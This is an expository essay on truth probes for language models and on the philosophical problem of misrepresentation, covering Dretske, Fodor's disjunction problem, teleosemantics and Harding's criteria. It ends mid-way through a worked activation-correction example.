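# Accuracy and the Capacity for Error as Conditions on Machine Belief

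## Truth probes and the question of belief

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity as it processes a statement to classify the statement as true or false. Researchers build truth probes to catch falsehoods that are hard to detect from the model's text, and they often describe a probe's output as what the model believes. Whether that description is right depends on what a belief is. People's beliefs about everyday matters are mostly accurate but sometimes wrong, so a state that could never be wrong, or that had no connection to the facts, would be a strange sort of belief.

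Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, describe a language model that assigns high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer. Sting sang in a band called The Police, which may explain the mistake. A probe on the model's internal states returns "no".

The probe's output is right about Sting, but it is wrong about the model if the model really does take Sting to be a police officer. If the model doesn't, and its "yes" comes from some quirk in how it turns internal states into answers, then the probe has read the model correctly and the answer is misleading. The two outputs alone don't show which is the case. We also can't assume that the probe is usually right when the two disagree. On BoolQ, a set of yes–no questions drawn from search queries, Liu and colleagues measured 61.8% accuracy for the answers of GPT-J, an early open model, and 62.5% for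 the probe, so the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

### What a probe reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), attention adds information from "New" and "Orleans" to the vector for "in". A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token, and a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability.

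The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Information moves only forward through the text, so the vector at a statement's last token is the first that can reflect the whole statement. Truth probes usually read there for that reason. Researchers find the best layer to read by trial. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, searched eleven models and found the best layer at the very end in the three GPT-2 models, but between 46% and 75% of the way through in the larger ones.

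A linear probe computes

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the output is near 1 on the true examples and near 0 on the false ones. The language model itself doesn't change. The weights $w$ define a truth direction, a line in activation space along which true and false statements separate. It doesn't take much data: Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements. Nor does it take much machinery. Cho and colleagues reduced the activations to between two and eight dimensions, averaged the vectors for correct answers and for incorrect ones, and assigned each new answer to the nearer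 average. That matched a trained probe almost exactly.

The examples have ground-truth labels, which are the answers the experimenter holds to be correct. The procedure doesn't check whether the model itself takes a statement to be true. If the model takes a false statement to be true, the label is still "false", and training penalizes the probe for any other output.

Researchers test a probe on statements that were not in its training data. Cho and colleagues also kept all the answers to each question on the same side of the train-test split, so that the probe couldn't benefit from training on a near-copy of a test statement. Even so, a probe can score well by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which researchers give word types random labels and measure how well a probe learns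 them.

Studies of truth probes often report two metrics, accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly, and it depends on a cut-off, usually 0.5. AUROC, which needs no cut-off, is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect. For example, a probe might give two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and two false ones scores of 0.7 and 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies all four as true, so its accuracy is 50%. Its AUROC is 1.0 because both true statements score higher than both false ones.

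Something close to this happens in a real model. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model 1,200 candidate conclusions to check against logical premises. Half were invalid, and the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 on logical structures it hadn't been trained on, but most of the information was also in the model's own output. The difference between the model's scores for YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. All the differences fell on the YES side of the cut-off, by 4.6 standard deviations on average, and moving the cut-off by a single fitted number raised accuracy to 81%. So the model appeared to accept 600 invalid conclusions, but it's doubtful that it believed they were valid, and Sting's case could be similar.

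### Decoding a property and using it

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, but the model may not use that information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from a small model that processes strings of brackets. Probes could decode from its activations how deeply the brackets nest, how far apart they are in the nesting structure, and which open bracket needs closing next. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on the model's performance, but performance collapsed when its attention to the bracket that needed closing was blocked.

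Truth probes have the same problem, in a milder form. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied an existing truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation vector into many separate features, to list the features the probe weighted most. They also listed the features to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. The lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing features from the overlap flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

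That is evidence against equating the probe's direction with whatever drives the answer, though the overlap is well above chance. Other interventions suggest that models do use the directions probes find. When Cho and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen2-7B along their probe's direction during text generation, the model's error rate went from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while random directions barely changed it. The nine-point difference is modest, but it shows that the model's answers depend in part on the direction the probe found, which probe accuracy alone could not show.

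### Belief, knowledge and content

Philosophers use "belief" for something ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) defines it as roughly the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) gives nearly the same definition. Belief in this sense requires neither conviction nor reflection. Someone who would reach for the coffee mug on their desk without looking believes it is there, even if they have never thought about whether it is.

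The content of a belief is a proposition, the sort of thing a sentence expresses, and it is what the belief represents as being so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and false otherwise. If Sting joined the police, the belief that he is a police officer would become true, but its content would stay the same.

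Knowledge, unlike belief, must be true. Nobody can know that Sting is a police officer, because he isn't one. A person who claims to know it only believes it. Machine-learning papers often use "know" more loosely. Villuri and colleagues define what a model "knows" at a layer by how well a linear classifier can predict the correct verdict from that layer. By this definition, a model could know something that never affects what it does. The definition also does not cover what the model mistakenly takes to be true.

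Whether a language model has beliefs in the full human sense is a separate dispute. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, avoids it by using a broader category. Chalmers argues that a thermostat has no beliefs in the ordinary sense but plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees, which is enough to treat it as having a generalised attitude to a proposition. Such a state can still be false, as when the sensor sticks at 60 on a warm day. The next section covers what justifies calling the state false, since on some theories a state's errors become part of its meaning (the disjunction problem).

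Even under the wider category, not every correlation is a representation. Chalmers accepts the objection that correlations are easy to find, and suggests using interventions to strengthen the case that a decoded state has the content a probe assigns to it. For false beliefs in particular, Chalmers treats behaviour as evidence, on the grounds that a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer to a question probably has a false belief about it.

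### Where a truth detector and a belief reader differ

In this section, a truth detector is a probe whose output follows the facts, even where the model is mistaken, and a belief reader is one whose output follows the model's beliefs, including the mistaken ones. A statement can be true or false, and the model can accept it (take it to be true) or reject it, which gives four combinations.

| Statement | Model's stance | Truth detector's output | Belief reader's output |
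|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accepts | True | True |
| True | Rejects | True | **False** |
| False | Accepts | False | **True** |
| False | Rejects | False | False |

The outputs differ only in the two middle rows, where the model is wrong. Suppose the model is right about 950 of 1,000 statements. A flawless truth detector would match the ground-truth labels on all 1,000, and a flawless belief reader would match them on 950. Real probes are noisy, so one that scores 93% could be a poor version of either. The two flawless probes would give opposite outputs on the 50 statements the model gets wrong, so only those statements can tell the two kinds of probe apart, and an average score over all 1,000 obscures the difference.

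Some studies remove these statements on purpose. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discards every question on which the model's default answers disagree with the ground truth. This is sensible for testing whether a probe still recovers what a model demonstrably knows when the model plays a character with contrary views. But it leaves both middle rows empty, so a probe could pass the test perfectly whether it tracks truth or the model's beliefs.

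Keeping the wrong cases requires deciding what the model accepts, and what it says is an uncertain guide. Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures and assert claims that were credible in their day but are now known to be false. On a scale where 0 is the average probe score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to stay in character raised the score of the period beliefs by only 0.05. The probe alone can't show that the model was merely acting, because that would assume the probe measures belief, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something like the likelihood of a statement. They therefore also tested behaviour. The fine-tuned models defended the period claims 14.2% of the time when challenged with "Are you sure?" and reasoned from them on related questions 34.5% of the time. A model that drops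 a claim so readily hasn't accepted it in the way the table requires.

Two experiments that trained probes on correct answers suggest that the same training method can produce either kind of probe. Cho and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 across eleven models. On the four models used for comparison, scores computed from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gave to an answer being true, reached only 0.44 to 0.64. Cho and colleagues explain that the models confidently assert the misconceptions, so the outputs reflect belief while the probes reflect correctness, which would make the probes truth detectors. This explanation needs some caution because the AUROC pools every question in the set, and Qwen2-7B got 56% of a held-out portion wrong, which leaves many questions on which it didn't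 fall for the misconception. The probes also did little better than chance, or worse, on other datasets (average AUROC 0.39 to 0.66), so part of what they learned may be specific to TruthfulQA.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, got the opposite result. They too trained probes on correct and incorrect answers, then applied them to answers the models had produced themselves. For instance, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer Hillary Clinton, yet say in a separate conversation that she was born elsewhere. The probes were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting whether the model would go on to retract its answer. Pushing activations toward the "incorrect" side made the models retract more than 70% of the time, and pushing them the other way nearly stopped retractions. The probes seem to detect the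 model's belief if that means its stance at that moment, but not if it means the answer the model gives in a separate conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. When a probe was fitted on the first turn of a dialogue and then frozen, its output followed whichever answer the model kept after the user spoke again.

A candidate for a belief state must be reasonably accurate and also capable of error. If it is seldom right even on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs, it can't help explain why the model does well, and there is little reason to call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein make this a formal requirement, the accuracy condition. But the state must also be able to be wrong when the model is wrong. If it could never represent Sting as a police officer, however firmly the model took him for one, it would not be the model's belief about Sting.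 A probe that matches the ground-truth labels perfectly while the model goes on making mistakes does very well on accuracy, but its perfect score counts against it on the second requirement.

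## How a state can be about something and still be wrong

Smoke means fire, and a certain kind of spot means measles. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it can't be false. If the spots turn out to be paint, they never meant measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" doesn't guarantee that Colleen is ill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, so it can be meaningful and false. Beliefs can too. A language model's activations look more like the spots, because a probe finds a correlation in them.

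Since the late 1970s, philosophers have tried to explain how a physical state that merely correlates with something could come to have a meaning that allows for error. Much of the difficulty comes from a rule they have mostly accepted: the explanation may mention causes, probabilities and natural history, but not meanings or intentions, since those are what it is supposed to explain.

### Why information can't be false

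Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises one of the main attempts, a book from 1981. It starts from a definition. A signal $r$ carries the information that a thing $s$ has the property $F$ if and only if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{while} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if the probability of fuel, given the reading, is 1. The second clause excludes anything the receiver could be sure of without looking at the gauge.

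It follows that information is never false. If a gauge can read "quarter full" when the tank is empty, the probability of fuel given that reading is below 1, so the reading doesn't carry the information that there is fuel, even when there is some. Dretske says false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could give a probability of 0.91 to an animal's being brown and 0.91 to its being a horse, but only about 0.83 to its being a brown horse (if the two are independent). It would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Second, with the same cut-off, information could disappear along a chain. If the probability were 0.91 at each of two links, the probability across the whole chain could drop below 0.9, although each link passed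 the information on. Third, someone who knows only that 94 of the 100 balls in a bag are red cannot know that a ball drawn at random is red, and any other cut-off below 1 would be arbitrary. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, called the requirement a mistake, though not one that was fatal to the general plan.

Hardly any instrument reaches a probability of 1 if we count every conceivable fault, since the spring in a voltmeter might always weaken. Dretske therefore holds such things fixed and calculates the probabilities on that basis, as communication engineers do. So whether a signal carries information depends partly on what we are prepared to treat as fixed.

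Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention other accounts that relax the definition, so that a state only has to raise the probability that something is so. Such a state can occur when the thing isn't so, but a theory of error also has to say which of the many things the state makes more probable is the one it means.

### The horse and the cow at night

Someone looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. The state in their brain is the one that normally occurs when they see horses. *Covariance II*, a chapter on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, describes the crude causal theory, on which a mental symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes it. Horses reliably cause this symbol, but so do cows on dark nights, and the theory gives no grounds for excluding the cows. The symbol should therefore mean "horse or cow at night". Since the animal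 outside is a cow at night, the person has made no mistake on this theory.

Fodor (1984) gave the disjunction problem a general form in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. Suppose that situations of type S usually cause a state R, and that situations of type T sometimes cause it too. We would like to say that R means S and that the T cases are errors. But R correlates better with "S or T" than with S alone. If correlation fixes meaning, R means "S or T", and the T cases are correct.

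Suppose the state occurs 100 times, 95 times in front of a horse and five times in front of a cow at night. Given the state, the probability of a horse is 0.95, and the probability of a horse or a cow at night is 1. By Dretske's definition, the state carries only the information that there is a horse or a cow at night. If we lower the required probability to 0.9, the state also carries the information that there is a horse, but the disjunction still fits better. Adding an alternative to a description can never make it less probable, so we can keep any further mistake from counting as one by adding its cause to the description. The only limit is a description that covers everything, which Dretske's second clause rules out because its probability was already 1 without the state.

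A related problem is that the horse causes the brain state through intermediate causes, including a pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that a causal theory has to explain why the state is about the horse and not about one of these. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, argue that a theory must solve both problems together, which they call "the hard problem". A language model receives everything as text, so the nearer causes that its state could be about include properties such as sounding like a sentence from an encyclopedia.

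### Dretske's learning period

Dretske accepted that a belief must be able to misrepresent, and used maps to explain how it could. Blue ink on a map means water, even where a careless map-maker has put it on dry land, because map-makers use blue ink to carry that information. The type of mark has a function that a particular mark can fail to perform. Nobody assigns functions to brain states, so Dretske proposed that they acquire them through learning. A child learning what a bird is sees birds and other animals, and gets feedback, until something in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. From then on the response means "bird". If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the response has occurred without the information it developed to carry, and the child has a false belief.

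Fodor objected that there is no clear moment when learning stops and use begins, which is a problem if the difference between truth and falsity depends on it. He also objected that the account can't explain how anything innate could be false. His main objection is that if an airplane had flown past on the last day of training, the child would have said "bird" then as well. On this account, then, the training established a response to birds or airplanes, and the child is right when they later call an airplane a bird.

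One could reply that a teacher would have corrected the child, but this separates the birds from the airplanes only because the teacher intends "bird" to apply to birds. The explanation then relies on somebody's intentions, which the rule forbids. Fodor also doubted that Dretske would accept this reply, since it replaces the correlation between symbol and world with the teacher's wishes.

In another of Dretske's examples, a child learns the word "water" from samples of water. All water contains oxygen, so the child also gets the information that the samples contain oxygen. To find out whether the child has learned to respond to water or to oxygen, Dretske suggests testing the child on things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust. A child who called rust "water" would presumably have learned the wrong concept. Yet a child who calls an airplane "bird" is supposed to have the right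 concept and to be misapplying it. Both children apply a word to something it doesn't name, and a theory of error has to explain why the airplane case is a mistake and the rust case is a difference in meaning.

### Functions and the magnetic bacteria

In 1986 Dretske turned to function to explain how a state can be wrong. When a faulty doorbell rings by itself, we still take the ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, because that is what doorbells are for. Doorbells get their function from us, and Dretske wanted an example of a natural function. As Feser (2010) recounts, he found one in certain marine bacteria, which swim along the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere they swim toward magnetic north, which also takes them downward, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that harms them. If the function of this magnetic sense is to point toward water without oxygen,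 then a magnet held over the water could make it misrepresent where that water is and send a bacterium up to the surface.

The magnetic sense may not have made an error, however. DeLancey, in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, notes that oxygen has no part in turning the bacterium. The magnetic field does that, so on an information account the sense appears to indicate north. If its function is to indicate the direction of the local field, it was accurate even beside the magnet. Function explains how error is possible once we know what the function is, but the facts here seem to allow two functions, and under one of them there was no error.

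The philosopher Ruth Millikan answers this by looking at what uses the signal. Swimming helps the bacterium only if it leads away from oxygen, so the signal is about the direction away from oxygen. *Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to monkeys that have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When monkeys hear the leopard call, they run into the trees, which helps them survive if there is a leopard. The call is therefore true when there is a leopard and false when there isn't, whatever made the caller give it.

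This narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it. A rabbit that freezes whenever it sees something that looks like a dog survives as well as one that freezes at dogs. Defenders of functions reply that only real dogs eat rabbits, and critics answer that "predator" would then be a better description than "dog". Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) also has a more specific problem, because it tries to explain representation by combining function with correlation. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued in *Indication and adaptation* that this combination fails, though in ways that point toward a better theory.

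Another worry is that errors can happen even when everything is working. Fodor observed that if a state is wrong only when a mechanism malfunctions or conditions are abnormal, then any belief a healthy mind forms in good conditions must be true, which seems far too generous. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, makes a similar argument against Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. It might turn out, for example, that nothing in the world has the colours we see. Our experiences of colour would then be wrong every time and in the same way, and theories that tie meaning to what a state tracks have difficulty allowing for this.

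### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he developed from 1987 onward, uses neither a learning period nor a function. It starts from the thought that the cow causes the "horse" state only because it looks like a horse, and horses cause that state. If horses didn't cause it, cows at night wouldn't either. But if cows at night stopped causing it, perhaps because the person got better glasses, horses still would. The link from cows depends on the link from horses and not the other way round. As the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the theory, a symbol means "horse" if:

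1. it is a law that horses cause the symbol;
2. anything else that causes the symbol does so only because horses do, while the link from horses doesn't depend on these other links in return;
3. the dependence holds at any given moment, and isn't just a matter of which link came first.

The third condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but nobody thinks that salivating means "food". The theory also explains why the symbol doesn't mean "horse or cow at night". The law that horses or cows at night cause the symbol holds only because horses cause it, so the symbol means "horse", and applying it to a cow is a mistake.

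One objection is that some causes bypass the senses. A microelectrode in the right place could produce the "horse" state whether or not horses could, so the second condition fails. Things that nobody can tell apart are another problem. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once called both "jade" because they couldn't distinguish them. If either mineral stopped causing the "jade" state, the other would stop too, so the dependence isn't asymmetric. Critics also ask why a set of brain cells should have causes arranged in this way. The obvious explanation is that the person takes the cow for a horse, but that already assumes the state means "horse". The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that no solution to the disjunction problem is commonly agreed to succeed.

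### A truth direction that fires on misconceptions

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue between John and Steve, applies the problem to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Suppose an image network has a vector for horses that becomes active when the network processes a picture of a cow at night. A researcher looking for a vector that is active if and only if there is a horse will reject this one, or decide that it stands for a mix of things. But the vector could still stand for horses, and the network could have mistaken the cow for a horse.

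A truth direction raises the same difficulty. It might fire (give a high score) on true statements and stay low on most false ones, but also fire on popular misconceptions, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. Such a direction could mean at least two things.

| Statement | Does it fire? | If it means "true" | If it means "true or widely repeated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, widely repeated | Yes | Correct | Correct |
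| True, obscure | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| False, widely repeated | Yes | **Wrong** | Correct |
| False, obscure | No | Correct | Correct |

Suppose the direction fires on 500 statements, of which 460 are true and 40 are misconceptions. When it fires, the probability that the statement is true is 0.92, and the probability that it is true or widely repeated is 1. Testing more statements wouldn't show whether the direction means "true" or "true or widely repeated", because both readings predict the same firing. They differ only on whether firing on a misconception is an error, and that depends on what the direction means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* makes the same point about beliefs: whether a belief about today's weather is true depends both on the weather and on whether the belief is that today is sunny or that it is rainy.

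This problem is deeper than aliasing, where two labels agree on every training example but a well-chosen new example can separate them (a later section covers experiments that do this). Here the researcher already has the separating examples and knows how the direction responds to them. The answer key doesn't settle what a high score means, because it records only that people use more than a tenth of their brains. Simplicity doesn't clearly favor "true" either, because "true" is the simpler description in English but we don't know that it is simpler for the model.

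Landau and Keren make this argument about machine learning in general. They argue that comparing how different models arrange the same inputs cannot show what an internal state represents, or how a system distinguishes a correct representation from an error. They are criticizing the claim that large models are converging on a single picture of reality, which is based on similarities between these arrangements.

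In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain that a state that carries information must also have a task before it can be wrong. Their example is a region of the human brain that responds to faces. Suppose it responds in exactly the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. If a representation is just a state that carries information, the region represents "face or face-like object" and is never wrong. If we assume that its task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. Similarly, misconceptions become errors if we assume that the truth direction's task is to mark what is true. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher supplies this assumption, and that their framework can't settle disagreements about which task is the right one. The task is open to dispute for language models because, as Goldstein and Levinstein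 point out, training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, only to produce plausible or pleasing text.

Baker and colleagues also describe how the format of information could allow for error. The brain's responses to faces and to outlets might differ in a way that the brain areas reading those responses are too simple to detect. The brain would then mistake some outlets for faces, even though the responses contained the information needed to tell them apart. A truth direction could go wrong in the same way if the model's activations separated truths from misconceptions along a curved boundary but its later layers could read only along a straight line. To show that this happens, a researcher would need evidence of how the later layers read the activations.

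### What each theory would require us to find out

Dretske's learning period has a clearer end in a language model than in a child, because training stops and the weights are fixed. This weakens Fodor's first objection somewhat. But a language model has no teacher to keep misconceptions out of its training text, so the direction probably responded to them while it was still forming. To defend the claim that the direction means "true", a researcher would have to examine copies of the model saved during training and find that the direction first came to respond to truths alone. Even then, Fodor could ask how it would have responded to a misconception at that stage. The labels on a probe's training examples can't replace this history, because they shape the probe only after the model has formed the state that the probe reads.

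On a theory of functions, what the direction represents depends on why training kept it. Landau and Keren report that on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view, functions can come from learning and design as well as evolution, so a language model could have them. Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as a kind of selection, in which a set of weights has the function of helping to reduce the model's prediction errors. John and Steve compare this to the heart, which both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, though only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. The direction's firing on misconceptions could be a side effect, like the thumping. A researcher could test this by removing the direction from saved copies of the model and seeing which predictions got worse. If the direction mainly helped with text whose continuation depends on the facts, such as a worked calculation, "true"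 would be the better reading. If it helped just as much with text that repeats misconceptions, such as the claim that we use a tenth of our brains, the disjunction would be the better reading. The second result would not be surprising, because a model has to predict what people write, including their mistakes.

Testing Fodor's theory would require breaking one link at a time. Suppose researchers retrained a model until the direction no longer fired on true statements. If it also stopped firing on misconceptions, and if separately training it not to fire on misconceptions left its response to truths intact, then the misconception link would depend on the truth link and not the reverse, as Fodor's theory requires. This evidence would be indirect, because retraining takes time and Fodor's dependence has to hold at a single moment. There may also be no asymmetry to find if well-supported truths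 and popular misconceptions look the same in the training text. Breaking either link might then break the other, as with the links from jadeite and nephrite to "jade". Researchers can also push activations along any truth direction directly, whatever the statement says, much as a microelectrode could trigger a thought regardless of what is in front of the thinker.

### Error in the predictions a state leads to

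A commenter on the forum dialogue rejected the appeal to functions altogether. The commenter argued that we can be wrong about whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet even if our evolution never depended on the difference. On this view, the label "horse" is arbitrary and can't be right or wrong by itself, but the predictions someone makes because of it can be wrong. Suppose the person at the window is about to point a flashlight at the animal. If they confidently expect to see a horse and then see a cow, they were wrong. If they expect brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, their state may simply mean "horse or cow at night", in which case they weren't wrong.

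This suggestion is practical for truth directions because the two readings have different consequences. If it is true that people use only a tenth of their brains, then most brain injuries should do little harm. If the claim is only "either true or widely repeated", nothing follows about injuries. So a researcher can ask the model what would happen to someone who lost part of their brain, and see whether its answer depends on the misconception. Sturgeon and colleagues looked for an effect of this kind when they tested whether models reasoned from outdated claims on related questions.

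But the predictions must have meanings too. The expectation that the flashlight will show a horse is another state of the same brain, and someone determined to deny any error could say that it is an expectation of either a horse or a cow in good light. The commenter can answer that the person would be surprised to see a cow, but we then have to explain why that surprise makes the earlier state wrong about the animal. This problem matters for language models as well. Their most basic predictions are about the next token, and these have a clear standard of success, which is the token that actually comes next. Because that standard concerns text, a model that continues a self-help article with a remark about the unused nine-tenths of the brain may have predicted the article perfectly, even though the remark is false. Steve similarly says in the dialogue that a language model may be doing its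 own job well when it writes that the earth is flat, and that only we regard the sentence as false.

Another commenter proposed that the response was a malfunction because it was about to be corrected. If the person tells a friend about the horse and the friend points out the cow's horns, the person will be less likely to make the same mistake again. This proposal avoids the difficulty that nobody's ancestors may ever have been selected for telling horses from cows in the dark. But it has the odd implication that whether a deployed language model's state was wrong would depend on whether its developers later retrained it, and on what.

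### Errors by the model's own standard

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) makes a point similar to Steve's about the flat earth. Wu requires that a misrepresentation count as a failure within the system's own organisation, and not only in an observer's judgment. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and a neural network's activations encode statistical patterns in its training data, but Wu counts neither as sufficient for representation because neither requires a capacity for this kind of error. A probe's score against an answer key doesn't establish that capacity, because the experimenter supplies the standard. Wu also doubts that existing theories can explain how any system first comes to have such representations. Dretske's learning period, for instance, seems to assume a learner whose parts are already organised to use the signal.

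Baker and colleagues are more permissive and accept several notions of representation for different purposes. Under one of these, a misrepresentation is the internal state responsible for an error. If a robot's hand closes on empty air, some internal state probably had the effect that would have been appropriate if an object had been there, and that state is the misrepresentation. They distinguish this from misuse. For example, a person who puts on prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of a cup, although their visual system still carries the information about where it is. Similarly, the model that called Sting a police officer could have contained the right information but used it incorrectly when producing its answer.

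This gives researchers something to test, and Harding's criteria, in the next section, include use and error in the assessment of a probed state. For the imagined truth direction, researchers would lower its score on the misconception about brains and change nothing else. If the model then stopped concluding that brain injuries are mostly harmless, the direction would have been playing the same role for a falsehood as it does for truths. That would favour the reading on which the direction means "true" and is wrong in this case, because the fact that a claim is widely repeated doesn't support a conclusion about injuries. If only the model's guesses about what people say changed, the disjunctive reading would have more support. Landau and Keren likewise recommend tracing how the parts of a model that receive a state use it.

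Even a clear result would leave open whether the network had misrepresented something or the researcher had mismeasured it, a distinction drawn by one of the forum's commenters. If a cat detector also responds to raccoons, the network may confuse the two animals, or the researcher's method may have picked out a slightly wrong direction while the network's own cat detector works perfectly. The network might also confuse the animals in one layer and correct the error in a later one. Mismeasurement or later correction could also explain a truth direction that fires on misconceptions, and in either case the model as a whole would not have the false belief.

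## Accuracy and possible error as tests for machine belief

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns conditions on representation that philosophers widely accept into experiments on neural networks. Its examples come from grammar, such as whether a model treats a word as a noun, but the same steps apply to truth.

Harding divides a model in two at some layer. The earlier layers turn an input $s$ into an activation vector $h(s)$, and the later layers turn that vector into an output. The model has a task, and some measure tells us how good each output is. Harding suggests that the activations represent a property $Z$ of the inputs if they meet three criteria:

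1. Information: the activations carry information about $Z$.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent $Z$ for some input.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, and not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

### From criteria to measurements

The first criterion uses mutual information, which is the amount by which learning $h$ reduces our uncertainty about $Z$:

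$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h).$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ before we see the activations, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. $H(Z \mid h)$ is hard to calculate, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss gives an upper bound on it. This loss is a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. The mutual information is therefore at least $H(Z)$ minus the expected loss. If half the statements in a set are true, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about truth. A high loss doesn't show that the activations carry little information, because a better probe might find more.

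For the second criterion, a researcher removes some of the information and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. An intervention $a$ counts as removing information only if it makes every successful and plausible probe $g$ less certain:

$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).$$

A probe is plausible if it might resemble what the later layers do. Harding suggests, for instance, that it should be linear and no larger than necessary. The intervention must also leave the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged.

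The revised version of the paper adds that the output must get worse "in an expected way", and gives an example from a referee. After "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, both should move toward 50%. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", it may do worse at its task, but it still has the information we meant to remove.

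The third test works in the opposite direction. The researcher moves the activation so that every plausible probe's output comes closer to the true label:

$$D_{KL}(p_Z(s) \,\|\, g(a(h(s)))) < D_{KL}(p_Z(s) \,\|\, g(h(s))).$$

Here $p_Z(s)$ puts all its probability on the true label, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the probe's output is from that distribution. If the model's output then improves in an expected way, and the researcher has changed nothing else, the original activation misrepresented $Z$. This is different from having no representation of $Z$, where the activations carry no information about $Z$ for any input and so there is nothing to correct.

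### Correcting one activation

Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects the model has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. To illustrate the correction, suppose the model's activation for the word has only two numbers, $h = (0.5, 2)$, and a probe for nouns has weights $w = (2, -1)$ and no offset. The probe's score is $2 \times 0.5 - 2 = -1$, which gives a probability of 0.27 that the word is a noun.

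One common method takes steps in whichever direction most reduces the probe's loss. For this probe and the label "noun", a step of size 1 adds $(1 - 0.27)\,w$ to the activation:

$$h' = (0.5, 2) + 0.73 \times (2, -1) = (1.96, 1.27).$$

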